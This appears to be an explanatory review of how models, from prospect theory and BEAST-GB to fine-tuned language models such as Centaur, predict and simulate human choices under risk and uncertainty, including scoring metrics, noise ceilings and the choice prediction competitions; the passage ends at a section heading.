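# Modelling human judgement under uncertainty: how AI systems predict and imitate human decisions, and where they fail

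## What it means to model human judgement under uncertainty

A model of human judgement under uncertainty is a rule, now usually a computer program, that takes a description of a decision with an uncertain outcome and returns a choice or the probability of each choice. The decision may be which of two lottery tickets to choose, whether to release a defendant before trial, or which of several wounded people to treat first. Some models are a single equation with one or two adjustable numbers. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Researchers can instruct these models to answer as a person would.

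### Why people build such models

People who design systems around others' decisions want to predict those decisions. For example, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) says that good forecasts of how people resolve moral dilemmas could inform the design of driverless cars and kidney exchange programmes. Robot engineers similarly want what *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls a forward model, which predicts a person's decision from their situation.

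Researchers also build models to replace the people in their studies, because studies with human participants are slow and expensive. A common method is to give a language model somebody's age, sex and education, describe an experiment, and ask how such a person would respond. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) review this work in *This human study did not involve human subjects* and list other reasons for using models. Questionnaires can be longer because a model does not tire, and a model might stand in for people who are hard to recruit, such as elites and small minorities, or even for people of the past. Hullman and colleagues also find little consensus on how to show that the simulated answers are valid.

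Developers normally test an AI system by comparing its output with the right answer, but some decisions have no agreed right answer. Two experienced officers facing the same battlefield, for example, may choose differently without either being provably wrong. For such decisions, *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), an announcement from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, proposes measuring algorithms against trusted human decision-makers. The idea comes from medical imaging, where radiologists disagree about the exact edge of an organ, so testers check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the spread of outlines that experts drew.

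The builder of a triage system uses human judgement as a substitute for correct answers that nobody has, whereas a forecaster tries to predict people's choices accurately, even when those choices are foolish.

### What the model should match

A model's target is what its builders want its output to match, which may be what people do, what they would endorse on reflection, or what is correct. These targets are easy to confuse because they coincide in simple cases, but they can differ.

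The psychologist Jonathan Baron supplies the makings of an example. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, notes that people lean towards whatever option they get by default, and that employers can therefore help new staff by making a diversified portfolio the default retirement plan rather than, say, shares in the company. Suppose an employer has done the opposite. A new employee never opens the form, and her savings go into company shares. Had she given it a weekend's thought, she would have said that she wanted safety and moved everything into a savings account. But she has forgotten inflation. Given how much risk she is willing to bear and what the various funds are likely to return, a diversified portfolio would serve her best. So "company shares" is the right output for a model of what she does, "savings account" for a model of what she would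 endorse after that weekend, and "diversified portfolio" for a model of what is correct. (More reflection, or better information, might bring her round to the portfolio. How much reflection counts is one of the awkward things about endorsement as a target.)

The meaning of "correct" depends on the kind of judgement. An estimate of a city's population is correct if it matches the number of people who live there. For decisions, as Baron points out, the right answer usually depends on the values of the person deciding, and researchers more often check whether a set of choices is coherent. They may also check for plain blunders, such as taking an option that is worse in some respects and better in none.

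Baron argues that the standard of good judgement should be kept separate from observations of what people do, and his reason also applies to AI. If psychologists assumed that people are rational and derived the standard from their behaviour, they would conclude that people are rational and need no help. A developer makes the same mistake by training a system on records of human choices and then treating agreement with those records as proof of good judgement. What people would endorse is even harder to determine, because no data set records it directly. It matters because ordinary people fall short of their own standards. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, describe normal people who have never thought about how they decide, or who have thought about it but cannot carry out the method they would like to use.

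### Predicting, simulating and explaining

Models that aim to match what people do can still have different jobs, such as prediction and simulation. Prediction means forecasting a person's next choice from their earlier choices. Simulation means producing a whole sequence of choices without any human choices as input. Being good at prediction does not guarantee that a model is good at simulation, as one demonstration shows.

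*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with two slot machines. One pays out on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%, and after 50 pulls the odds swap without warning. People take several pulls to notice and then change machines. A crude rule for predicting their choices is that each person will repeat their last one. For someone who changes machines once in 100 pulls, this rule correctly predicts 98 of the 99 pulls after the first, missing only the change. It is this accurate because it uses the person's actual choice after every pull. If it is given its own choices instead, it stays with one machine forever and never produces the change of mind that the experimenters wanted to study. The paper uses a milder version of the rule, which repeats the last choice with a fixed probability and fails in much the same way.

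Predicting a decision is different from explaining it. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) illustrates this with prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The theory has formulas that predict which of two gambles people will prefer. It also explains those preferences: people give losses more weight than gains, overestimate the likelihood of rare events, and judge outcomes against a reference point. A neural network, a flexible program that learns patterns from examples, may predict the same choices better without explaining them.

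Sometimes one can train an accurate network first and extract the reasons afterwards, but Reichman and his coauthors argue that in other cases no fast method is likely to exist. Suppose we want to predict whether someone will buy a car from a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it is electric and whether it is white. If each feature can have any numerical weight, a computer can quickly find weights that fit the data. If each feature must either count fully or not at all, the result is a far more readable account of the buyer, but finding it is NP-hard, which means that probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. This result concerns worst cases, and some simple theories of choice are easy to learn from data, but it weakens the hope that enough predictive power will automatically provide an explanation.

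Not everyone needs an explanation, though. A researcher who wants to try out an experiment on simulated participants can use an opaque program, as long as it produces realistic behaviour.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Under risk, the person choosing knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. For example, someone who holds one of the 200 tickets in a raffle with a single prize knows they have a 1 in 200 chance of winning.

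Under ambiguity, a person knows the possible outcomes but not all their probabilities. For example, a visitor waiting at a bus stop in an unfamiliar town on a Sunday knows that a bus may or may not come in the next ten minutes, but not how likely this is. Many people treat ambiguity differently from risk, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg argued using urns of coloured balls.

Deep uncertainty goes further. The DMDU Society, an association of people who work on such decisions, uses the term when the parties do not know or cannot agree on how actions lead to consequences, on the probabilities, or on which consequences to consider and how much each matters. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives a similar list joined by "and/or", so any one of these is enough. Parents helping a sixteen-year-old choose a trade that should last until the 2070s, for example, do not know how training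 will lead to jobs that far ahead. Any odds they named would be guesses, and they may disagree with the child, or with each other, about whether pay matters more than liking the work.

These distinctions affect which targets are available. Under risk, a researcher can work out what a consistent person with given tastes should choose and compare that with what people do. Under deep uncertainty, there may be no agreed calculation, and the judgement of trusted people may be the only available target. Risk is far easier to study because an experimenter can tell participants the odds, and the mathematics of choice is most developed there.

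### From values to choices

Offer someone 45 dollars for certain, or a coin toss that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs $z_i$, each multiplied by its probability $p_i$:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i z_i$$

A coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing has an expected value of 50 dollars, but many people would rather take a guaranteed 45. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the second 50 dollars may be worth less to them than the first.

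Expected utility allows for this. It is the same sum with each payoff replaced by its worth to the person choosing, $u(z_i)$:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(z_i)$$

In one simple version, used in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025), the researcher raises each payoff to a power $\alpha$ estimated from people's choices. When $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as expected value. When $\alpha = 0.5$, the worth of a payoff is its square root, so 100 dollars is worth 10, the coin toss is worth 5, and the certain 45 dollars is worth about 6.7. A person with this $\alpha$ would therefore choose the certain 45 dollars. They would value the coin toss the same as a certain 25 dollars, because the square root of 25 is also 5.

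Economists fit expected utility to data to describe what people do, while Baron treats maximising it as the main standard for what people should do. Choices that violate the formula are evidence against the description, but they are not by themselves a reason to drop the standard.

Neither formula allows for the fact that people facing the same options do not all choose alike, and that one person may choose differently on Tuesday. Modellers therefore add a rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax choice rule, under which better options are chosen more often but not always. For options A and B with values $V_A$ and $V_B$ it gives

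$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta V_A}}{e^{\beta V_A} + e^{\beta V_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow values. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity the option with the highest value is chosen every time (Wilson and Collins, 2019, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*).

If A is the 45 dollars, worth 6.7, and B is the coin toss, worth 5, the difference is about 1.7. The rule then predicts that people take the 45 dollars 70% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 97% of the time with $\beta = 2$. Only the difference between the values matters, so adding 10 to both does not change the prediction. Researchers can also use the rule in reverse, to infer from people's choices the values that would make those choices likely. Developers learn from people's comparisons of AI outputs in this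 way.

### Scores, and the best score anyone could get

Suppose that 70% of people do take the 45 dollars. How well can a model predict them?

How predictable human choice looks here depends on whether the model predicts each person's choice or the share of people who choose each option. A model that receives only the description of the problem does best on individual choices by always predicting the certain money, which is right 70% of the time. More data or computing power cannot improve on that, because nothing in the problem distinguishes the people who take the money from those who toss the coin. The same model can still exactly predict the share of people who take the money.

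The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given that people disagree with one another and with themselves. It depends on which score is used, because the common scores reward different things. The three models below address the same problem and differ only in the probability they give to a person choosing the guaranteed money.

| Probability given to the certain money | Individual accuracy | Squared error on the share | Average negative log-likelihood |
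|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (guessing) | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.0625 | 0.93 |

Individual accuracy is the proportion of single choices that the model predicts correctly. It does not distinguish the 70% model from the 95% model, since both predict the certain money every time. Squared error is the square of the gap between prediction and result, and mean squared error is its average over many problems. The error depends heavily on whether the model is predicting the share or single choices. The 70% model has an error of zero against the share, but a mean squared error of 0.21 against single choices, scored 1 for the certain money and 0 for the coin toss.

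Negative log-likelihood works on single choices too, but it uses the model's stated probability. It is the average, over all the choices people made, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. Lower scores are better. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, which is why the 95% model scores worse than guessing. The lowest expected score any model could achieve on this problem is 0.61.

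A researcher who picks the more accurate program can end up with the worse simulator. If 70% of people take the certain money, a program that predicts this choice for everyone is 70% accurate, but everyone in its simulated crowd agrees. A program that assigns the certain money to a random 70% of its simulated people reproduces the real crowd's split, but is right about individuals only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

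Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the results, not whether they are the right size. If 60%, 70% and 80% of people take the certain option in three problems, and a model predicts 20%, 50% and 80%, the correlation is 1, although the model's first prediction is 40 points too low and its predicted differences between problems are three times as large as the real ones. Hullman and her coauthors describe two large comparisons of real experiments with language-model simulations in which the models overestimated the effects, even though the correlations between real and simulated effect sizes were roughly 0.5 and 0.85.

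All of these scores can be misleadingly high for a model that has only memorised its data. A held-out test addresses this by scoring the model on people, problems or tasks that were not in its training data. The easiest held-out test uses new people doing a familiar task, and the hardest uses a new task.

A ceiling also holds only for a given set of inputs. The 70% limit applies to a model that receives just the problem. If the coin-tossers are the same people every time, a model that also receives each person's past choices can exceed it. Liang concludes that when a model is already close to the best its inputs allow, a cleverer formula won't help, and the researcher should measure something new.

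For models of particular people, researchers often ask each person the same questions twice and divide the model's accuracy by the share of answers the person repeats. If people repeat 75% of their answers and a model matches 60%, the model scores 80%. This is sensible, but a person's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Somebody who chooses certain money over a gamble on a random 70% of occasions will repeat their earlier answer only 58% of the time. A model that always predicts they will take the certain money is right 70% of the time, so it would score about 120%.

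How do researchers find the ceiling when nobody hands them the 70%? Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use a lookup table. If many people have answered each problem, the table records the best single prediction for each one, and its error on held-out answers approximates the lowest error possible. They then define a theory's completeness as the improvement it makes on a naive guess, divided by the improvement the table makes:

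$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{theory}}}{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{table}}}$$

Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, was 95% complete when it predicted how much money people would accept in place of a lottery, even though its mean squared error of 67.38 sounds poor. The best model the study tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. A raw score is hard to judge without knowing how predictable the outcome is. In the study's example, 55% accuracy would be excellent for predicting stock movements from past returns but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth.

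Lookup tables need many answers to each problem, and most data sets do not have them. One can instead estimate the highest achievable accuracy by looking for the point where new theories stop improving on old ones. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) tested a theory of choice on 142 people. The theory predicted 74% of decisions, against 73% for a version of prospect theory, and the paper's explanation for this apparent barrier is that choices are themselves probabilistic. That may well be right, but two theories can also reach similar scores because both miss the same thing. The other option is to train a large, flexible model and treat its score as the ceiling. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, recommend language models trained on human choices for this purpose, but only for the kinds of experiment that were in the training data.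 Even then, the model's score shows only that this accuracy is achievable and does not rule out a higher one.

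## Predicting choices between gambles: the choice prediction competitions

Choices between gambles with stated odds are the most thoroughly studied case of judgement under uncertainty. Researchers have run open competitions in which teams predict choices they have not seen. The best-known theory in this field is prospect theory, which a single choice can illustrate.

### Prospect theory on one choice

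In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Erev, Ert and colleagues report in *From Anomalies to Forecasts* that only 20% chose the gamble, although its expected value was higher, at $3,200.

Prospect theory changes both ingredients of the expected utility sum. It treats payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point, not as additions to a person's total wealth, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used these formulas for the value $v$ of a payoff and the weight $w$ of a probability:

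$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{for gains} \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{for losses} \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

They estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median $\alpha$ was 0.88, so each extra dollar adds slightly less value than the one before. The median $\gamma$ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. The median $\lambda$ was 2.25, so a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain.

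A gamble with a single prize is worth $w(p)\,v(x)$. (If there are several prizes, the formula applies $w$ to the chance of winning at least a given amount, hence the name "cumulative" prospect theory.) For the choice above,

$$v(3000) = 3000^{0.88} \approx 1148$$

$$w(0.8)\,v(4000) \approx 0.607 \times 1479 \approx 898$$

so the theory predicts the certain $3,000. The curve in the value function could not produce this result alone. With the true probability of 0.8 in place of 0.607, the gamble would be worth about 1,183 and would win. What tips the choice is that an 80% chance counts as only 61%, while certainty still counts in full.

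The same formulas handle two variations that Kahneman and Tversky also tried:

| Safer option | Riskier option | Values in prospect theory | People choosing the riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 1,148 and 898 | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 334 and 386 | 65% |
| Losing 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | −2,583 and −2,225 | 92% |

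Dividing both chances of winning by four should not change the choice of anyone who maximises expected utility, because the same option still has the higher expected utility. Yet most people switch to the 4,000. This is a version of a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. When the amounts are losses, most people choose the gamble over the certain loss, which the theory also predicts.

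On its own, though, prospect theory only ranks the options, so modellers usually apply a softmax choice rule to its values to predict how many people will choose each one.

Prospect theory covered four well-known departures from maximising expected value, and psychologists went on to document many more. Erev and colleagues list 14. Some of the models proposed to explain them assume that people distort probabilities, some that people use shortcuts such as picking the option most likely to win something, and some that people rely on small samples from memory. If each model works only for the departure it was built to explain, nobody knows which to use on a new problem. The economist Alvin Roth suggested that papers proposing such models include a toll-free telephone number that readers could call to ask when the model applies.

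### Described odds and experienced odds

Much of the difficulty in predicting these choices comes from experience. People often behave differently when a gamble is described to them in full than when they try it repeatedly and see what happens. This difference, called the description-experience gap, can reverse the standard findings.

Erev and colleagues measured both kinds of choice in one experiment. They gave 125 Israeli students 30 problems, with 25 choices in each. The screen always described the options. The students saw no results for the first five choices in each problem, but after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. At the end, the experimenters picked one choice at random and paid its outcome in real money.

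One problem was a smaller version of the familiar choice, offering 3 shekels for certain or an 80% chance of 4. The share of choices going to the gamble rose from 42% before any feedback to 65% in the last five rounds. When the same amounts were losses, it fell from 49% to 40%. In both cases, experience moved people towards the option with the higher expected value.

Feedback does not always improve people's choices. Another problem offered 1 shekel for certain or a 5% chance of 20, which have the same expected value. Choices of the gamble fell from 39% before feedback to 29% at the end. When the options were losing 1 shekel for certain or a 5% chance of losing 20, 64% chose the gamble by the end. After feedback, people behave as though rare events were rarer than they are. The classic result for described gambles is the opposite, with 72% preferring a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 to a certain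 5.

The students already knew the exact odds, so they learned nothing new from seeing the outcomes, and anyone who understood and believed the description should have ignored them. Another 29 students saw outcomes starting with their first choice, and their sensitivity to rare events began falling immediately. Repetition without feedback had, if anything, the opposite effect, so seeing the outcomes caused the decline.

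In many ordinary decisions, people have both a description of the possible outcomes and experience of them. Erev and his coauthors give the example of a device that records how people drive and rewards safe driving. Drivers would read about the rewards in a leaflet and also experience them as they drove each day. A model built only for described gambles, or only for learning from results, would leave out one of these two sources of information.

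All 14 classic effects appeared in the experiment, but mostly in weaker form. Only 20% of people took the gamble when the amounts were hypothetical thousands, compared with 42% when they were a few real shekels. The researchers had planned to study hypothetical money as well, but dropped the idea after a pilot. In the pilot, more than 30% of people chose a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 1,000 and a 90% chance of winning 1 over keeping what they had. Probably few of them would have done so with their own money.

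### How BEAST works

Erev, Ert and Ori Plonsky built a single model meant to cover all 14 oddities, with or without feedback. They called it BEAST, for best estimate and sampling tools. It has no curve for payoffs and no curve for probabilities. A simulated person chooses option A over option B if

$$[BEV_A - BEV_B] + [ST_A - ST_B] + e > 0$$

$BEV$ is the person's best estimate of an option's expected value. When the odds are known, it is the true expected value. $ST$ is the average of a small number of outcomes that the person imagines (one to three in the version fitted to the data). $e$ is random error, which is zero when one option is plainly better than the other.

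The simulated person imagines outcomes with one of four tools. Take the choice between a certain 3 shekels and an 80% chance of 4:

- The unbiased tool draws outcomes at their true odds. Four times in five the gamble pays 4 and beats the certain 3.
- The equal-weighting tool treats all outcomes as equally likely. The gamble becomes a coin toss between 4 and nothing, worth 2 on average.
- The sign tool registers only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss. Winning 3 is as good as winning 4, so the certain win looks better.
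- The pessimistic tool looks at the worst case, which is 3 for one option and nothing for the other. (It applies only under certain conditions, which this problem meets.)

The gamble's expected value is only 0.2 higher, so the imagined outcomes strongly affect the choice. Before feedback, three of the four tools tend to favour the certain 3. Once feedback begins, the simulated person relies less on those three tools and more on the unbiased one, which now draws from remembered rounds. The simulated person therefore chooses the gamble more often, as the students did.

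The model captures regret through the unbiased tool. A person who imagines only one to three outcomes will usually favour the option that comes out ahead most often, which is also the option they are least likely to regret. This explains the neglect of rare events. If a prize has a 5% chance, three draws will include no prize 86% of the time. To predict the share of people who choose each option, the modeller simulates many people who differ in how many outcomes they imagine, how much random error they make and how strongly they lean on the biased tools.

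In January 2015, Erev and his coauthors published BEAST along with their data on 90 problems and challenged other researchers to beat it on 60 new ones, in a contest known as CPC15. They released the results for the new problems only after the deadline. The 25 submissions included three versions of prospect theory and seven models that relied mainly on statistical methods such as machine learning, but variants of BEAST took the top 12 places. The winners, Cohen and Cohen, reported in *DC44* a mean squared error of 0.0058 on the 90 known problems and 0.0088 on the new ones.

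The entrants had BEAST's code to start from, which probably explains some of its dominance among the top entries. It does not explain why the other approaches finished lower.

### From BEAST to BEAST-GB

A theory like BEAST contains a list of things that matter to people, such as the worst case or the chance of regret, and a formula for combining them. Plonsky and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine-learning algorithm needs the formula, or whether it could learn a better way to combine the items on the list from data.

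An older study gave reason to expect that the list would be enough. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn had asked expert pathologists to judge slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease. A statistical formula that combined the features they noted predicted survival far better than their own overall forecasts did. Adding those forecasts to the formula did not always improve its predictions.

BEAST-GB gives the algorithm both. For each problem it receives:

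- 14 numbers that describe the problem, such as the payoffs, the probabilities and whether people have had feedback
- four simple comparisons, such as the difference between the two expected values
- 12 features taken from the ideas behind BEAST
- the choice share that BEAST itself predicts

One of the 12 features is the chance that A pays more than B, minus the chance that B pays more than A. If A is the certain 3 shekels and B is the 80% chance of 4, this is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so people who pick the certain money will probably regret it.

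GB stands for gradient boosting, a method that builds a prediction out of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests and then outputs a number. It might test whether BEAST predicts that more than 60% of people will choose option B, and then whether the problem leaves out B's odds. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones and adds a small fraction of its output to the total. The version that entered the next competition used 978 trees, each at most three tests deep.

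In tests after that competition, BEAST-GB's predictions became worse when Plonsky and his coauthors removed BEAST's prediction, and also when they removed the features behind it. BEAST-GB's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so the trees mostly made small adjustments to predictions that were already close. This makes BEAST-GB easier to explain than most programs with hundreds of trees. In nearly every case, its prediction depends mainly on expected values and the chance of regret.

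### The 2018 competition

CPC18 covered 270 problems. Entrants could train their models on 210 of them, including the 150 from CPC15, and had to predict the other 60. For each problem, a model had to predict the share of people choosing option B in each of five successive blocks of five choices. The full data contained 694,500 choices by 926 people, mostly Israeli undergraduates. The organisers revealed the 60 test problems one day after teams submitted their code, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them. Forty-six teams registered, and 20 models were submitted on time.

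The organisers converted each model's mean squared error into an equivalent number of observations (ENO), the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice became a better prediction than the model's.

Suppose that 70% of people choose some option. A single choice, scored 1 or 0, then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the average of $n$ randomly chosen people will miss the true share by a squared error of about $0.21/n$. If a model predicts 60%, its squared error is 0.01. The average of 21 people does equally well, since 0.21/21 is also 0.01, so the model's ENO is 21. A model that predicts 50% has a squared error of 0.04 and an ENO of only about 5. In general,

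$$\text{ENO} \approx \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{squared error of the model against the true share}}$$

BEAST-GB won with an ENO of 23.7. The best purely behavioural entry, a modified BEAST without machine learning, came second with 22.7. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2.

The gap between 23.7 and 15.2 is good evidence that theory helps when there are only 210 problems to learn from. The evidence that machine learning improved on BEAST is much weaker, because the difference between first and second place could easily have arisen by chance, and 14 of the other entries were not significantly worse than the winner.

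Plonsky and his coauthors then compared BEAST with older theories on described gambles without ambiguity or feedback, which are the problems the older theories were designed for. They fitted the older theories to 182 of these problems and tested all the theories, including BEAST, on 48 others. BEAST kept the settings that had been fitted to all kinds of problem. They also fed each theory's predictions into a random forest, a method that averages the output of many decision trees.

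| Model | ENO alone | ENO inside a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with a softmax rule | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Cumulative prospect theory without one | 0.97 | 6.13 |

An ENO of 0.97 means that observing a single person would predict choices slightly better than the theory does. Most of the theory's error comes from predicting that everyone will choose alike, which the softmax rule corrects. The remaining gap between 7 and 15 is harder to dismiss. Plonsky and his coauthors suspect that theories like Kahneman and Tversky's go wrong because they assume people understand and believe the stated odds.

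Prospect theory has done better elsewhere, however. In a comparison of 58 published models on another large data set, a variant of it was the best at predicting individual people's choices. BEAST also had some advantage in CPC18, since its creators helped to design the competition and its space of problems. The best-fitting settings for prospect theory in CPC18 were quite unlike those of 1992. The number that multiplies losses was 1.14, compared with 2.25 in 1992, so these students, playing for small sums, were hardly loss-averse. A model that uses 2.25 for a new group of people could easily be wrong.

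A second contest within CPC18 asked for predictions about individuals. For each of 30 people, entrants received 25 choices in each of 25 problems and had to predict that person's choices in five more problems. The baseline predicted that each person would behave like the average participant. None of the 12 submissions beat it, and the winner was largely a version of the same average.

A person's record of 625 choices was less useful than might be expected, because their behaviour in one kind of gamble is a poor guide to their behaviour in another. In the data of Erev and colleagues, the correlation between overweighting rare events and showing the Allais pattern was 0.0008. Tversky and Kahneman had already found no general trait of seeking or avoiding risk. Even when their students priced the same gamble twice, the two sets of prices had an average correlation of only 0.55. There were some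 consistencies, such as people who liked long shots in one problem tending to like them in others, but these were not enough to win the contest.

### When there is more data

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), several of whom had also built the winning entry to CPC18, argued in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* that the theory-free entry may have had too little data to learn from. Human choices are noisy, so a flexible program needs a great many of them to separate the pattern from the noise.

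Their first remedy was to generate training data from a theory, BEAST. They invented about 100,000 problems like those in CPC15 and 85,000 like those in CPC18, and used BEAST to predict how people would respond to each. They trained neural networks to copy those predictions, then continued training on the real choices in very small steps so that the networks would keep what they had learned. The networks beat the previous best results on both competitions, though they received only the descriptions of the gambles and none of the hand-made features.

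As a second remedy, they collected a larger dataset of over 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 problems. Even with this much data, training first on BEAST's predictions reduced the error.

Joshua Peterson and colleagues took this further in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), which made the data widely known as Choices13k. Their networks learned the curves for payoffs and probabilities from the data instead of using formulas fixed in advance, under constraints that kept the result readable as a theory. This recovered several older discoveries and showed that existing theories could be improved. In their new model, the way people treat payoffs and probabilities depends on which two gambles they are comparing.

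Later work on BEAST-GB suggests that hand-built theory still matters when data sets are large. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the CPC18 study, tested the model on two large data sets. BEAST-GB was more accurate than dozens of existing behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. The theory helped even where BEAST alone did poorly.

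They also tested BEAST-GB on kinds of experiment it had not seen. Its predictions were more accurate than those made by assuming that people would choose as others had in an earlier experiment. This harder held-out test partly answers the worry about home advantage, though the new experiments still consisted of gambles.

BEAST can also learn from large data sets. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky (2024) rewrote it as a function whose settings a computer can adjust gradually, as it does when training a neural network. On the largest public data set, this version was about as accurate as deep neural networks, and each part kept its psychological meaning. So at least for gambles, giving up a psychological explanation may add little accuracy.

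### Gambles described in words

All these models start from a list of payoffs and probabilities. People rarely have such a list when they choose a job or a pension. More often, someone gives them a vague and possibly slanted description of the options.

Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied 1,000 gambles of this kind, the TextualChoices-1K data set. A language model had turned numerical gambles into short descriptions without figures. In one problem, option A paid 1 for certain, while option B paid 5 with a probability of 0.23 and otherwise 2. B always paid more, so nobody who saw the numbers should choose A. But participants read only that A was consistent and could not offer any surprisingly high reward, and that B suited risk-takers who wanted the excitement of a larger gain, so a cautious person might sensibly pick A. About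 31 people made each choice, once and without feedback, and their bonus depended on what the underlying numerical gamble paid.

The researchers trained their models on 900 problems and tested them on the other 100:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on worded and numerical gambles | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on worded gambles only | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on worded gambles and BEAST's predictions | 0.0123 |
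| Neural network using numerical codes for the texts | 0.0138 |
| Language model answering as a participant | 0.0170 |
| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Features based on BEAST, extracted from the texts | 0.0395 |

Fine-tuning GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, worked best, and every attempt to incorporate BEAST either made no real difference or made the predictions worse. Because only 31 people answered each problem, a good share of the error comes from chance in who took part. If 70% of people in general would choose an option, chance alone contributes about 0.21/31, or 0.007, to the error. The best model was therefore probably closer to the noise ceiling than it appears from its raw score. But with only 100 test problems, a difference as small as the one between 0.0110 and 0.0121 may not mean much.

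On numerical gambles from Choices13k, the order was reversed, and BEAST-GB had a lower error (about 0.009) than the fine-tuned GPT-4o (0.0104). Both correctly predicted which option most people chose 89% of the time. Centaur is also a language model fine-tuned on human choices, but on a far larger scale.

Behavioural theory may still be useful for worded choices. Marantz and Plonsky tried only one theory, and their ways of applying it to text may have lost important parts of it. For example, "worst case" has a precise meaning when the worst payoff is on the screen, but its meaning is much less clear when an option is described as one that "cannot offer any surprisingly high rewards".

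The descriptions raise a different difficulty, because the language model was told to stress a gamble's advantages in some of them and its disadvantages in others. It could leave things out as long as it did not lie. GPT-4o may therefore have learned partly to predict how people respond to a favourable write-up, rather than how they weigh risks. That would make these results less useful as a theory of risk, but perhaps more useful for forecasting how people respond to advertisements.

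Lottery research does carry over somewhat: training on numerical gambles seems to have helped slightly with the worded ones, and BEAST-GB's success in new experiments shows that the regularities it captures are not confined to one laboratory. But even the most accurate model of numerical gambles cannot be applied to most ordinary decisions, because nobody has written down the payoffs and probabilities it needs as input. Somebody deciding whether to insure a house against flooding has a brochure, a neighbour's opinion and perhaps a memory of the last wet winter. Giving BEAST-GB an estimate of the true odds would not be enough, because the householder is not choosing between those odds. A forecaster would first need to know what the householder made of the brochure. The lottery experiments avoided this problem by showing participants the odds on screen.

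## Centaur: a language model trained on ten million experimental choices

BEAST-GB predicts choices between gambles, but it cannot predict how people explore, remember or plan. Centaur is an attempt to cover all of these with one model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) built it by fine-tuning (further training) a general-purpose language model on the records of 160 psychology experiments. They say it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

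### From experiment to text

The records form a data set called Psych-101, which holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Some chose between gambles, or between money now and more money later. Others played slot machines with unknown odds, sorted shapes by a hidden rule, or picked the odd one out of three objects.

The team rewrote every experiment by hand as plain text, with one document for each participant's whole session. In one experiment, people decided which trees to plant in two gardens. Each document begins with the instructions, including which keys accept and reject a tree, and then describes each trial in order. In one trial, a tree with a certain leafiness and branchiness came up for the north garden. The person pressed J to reject it and got 0 points, and the text adds that planting it would have earned 50. Double angle brackets around each key press mark the person's choices.

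This format lets one program read very different experiments, but it excludes those that lose too much when turned into words. It also changes the rest. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that the original participants often looked at pictures and worked under time pressure, and that nobody has given the text versions to people. We therefore don't know whether people would respond to the text versions as they did to the original tasks.

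### Training on the choices alone

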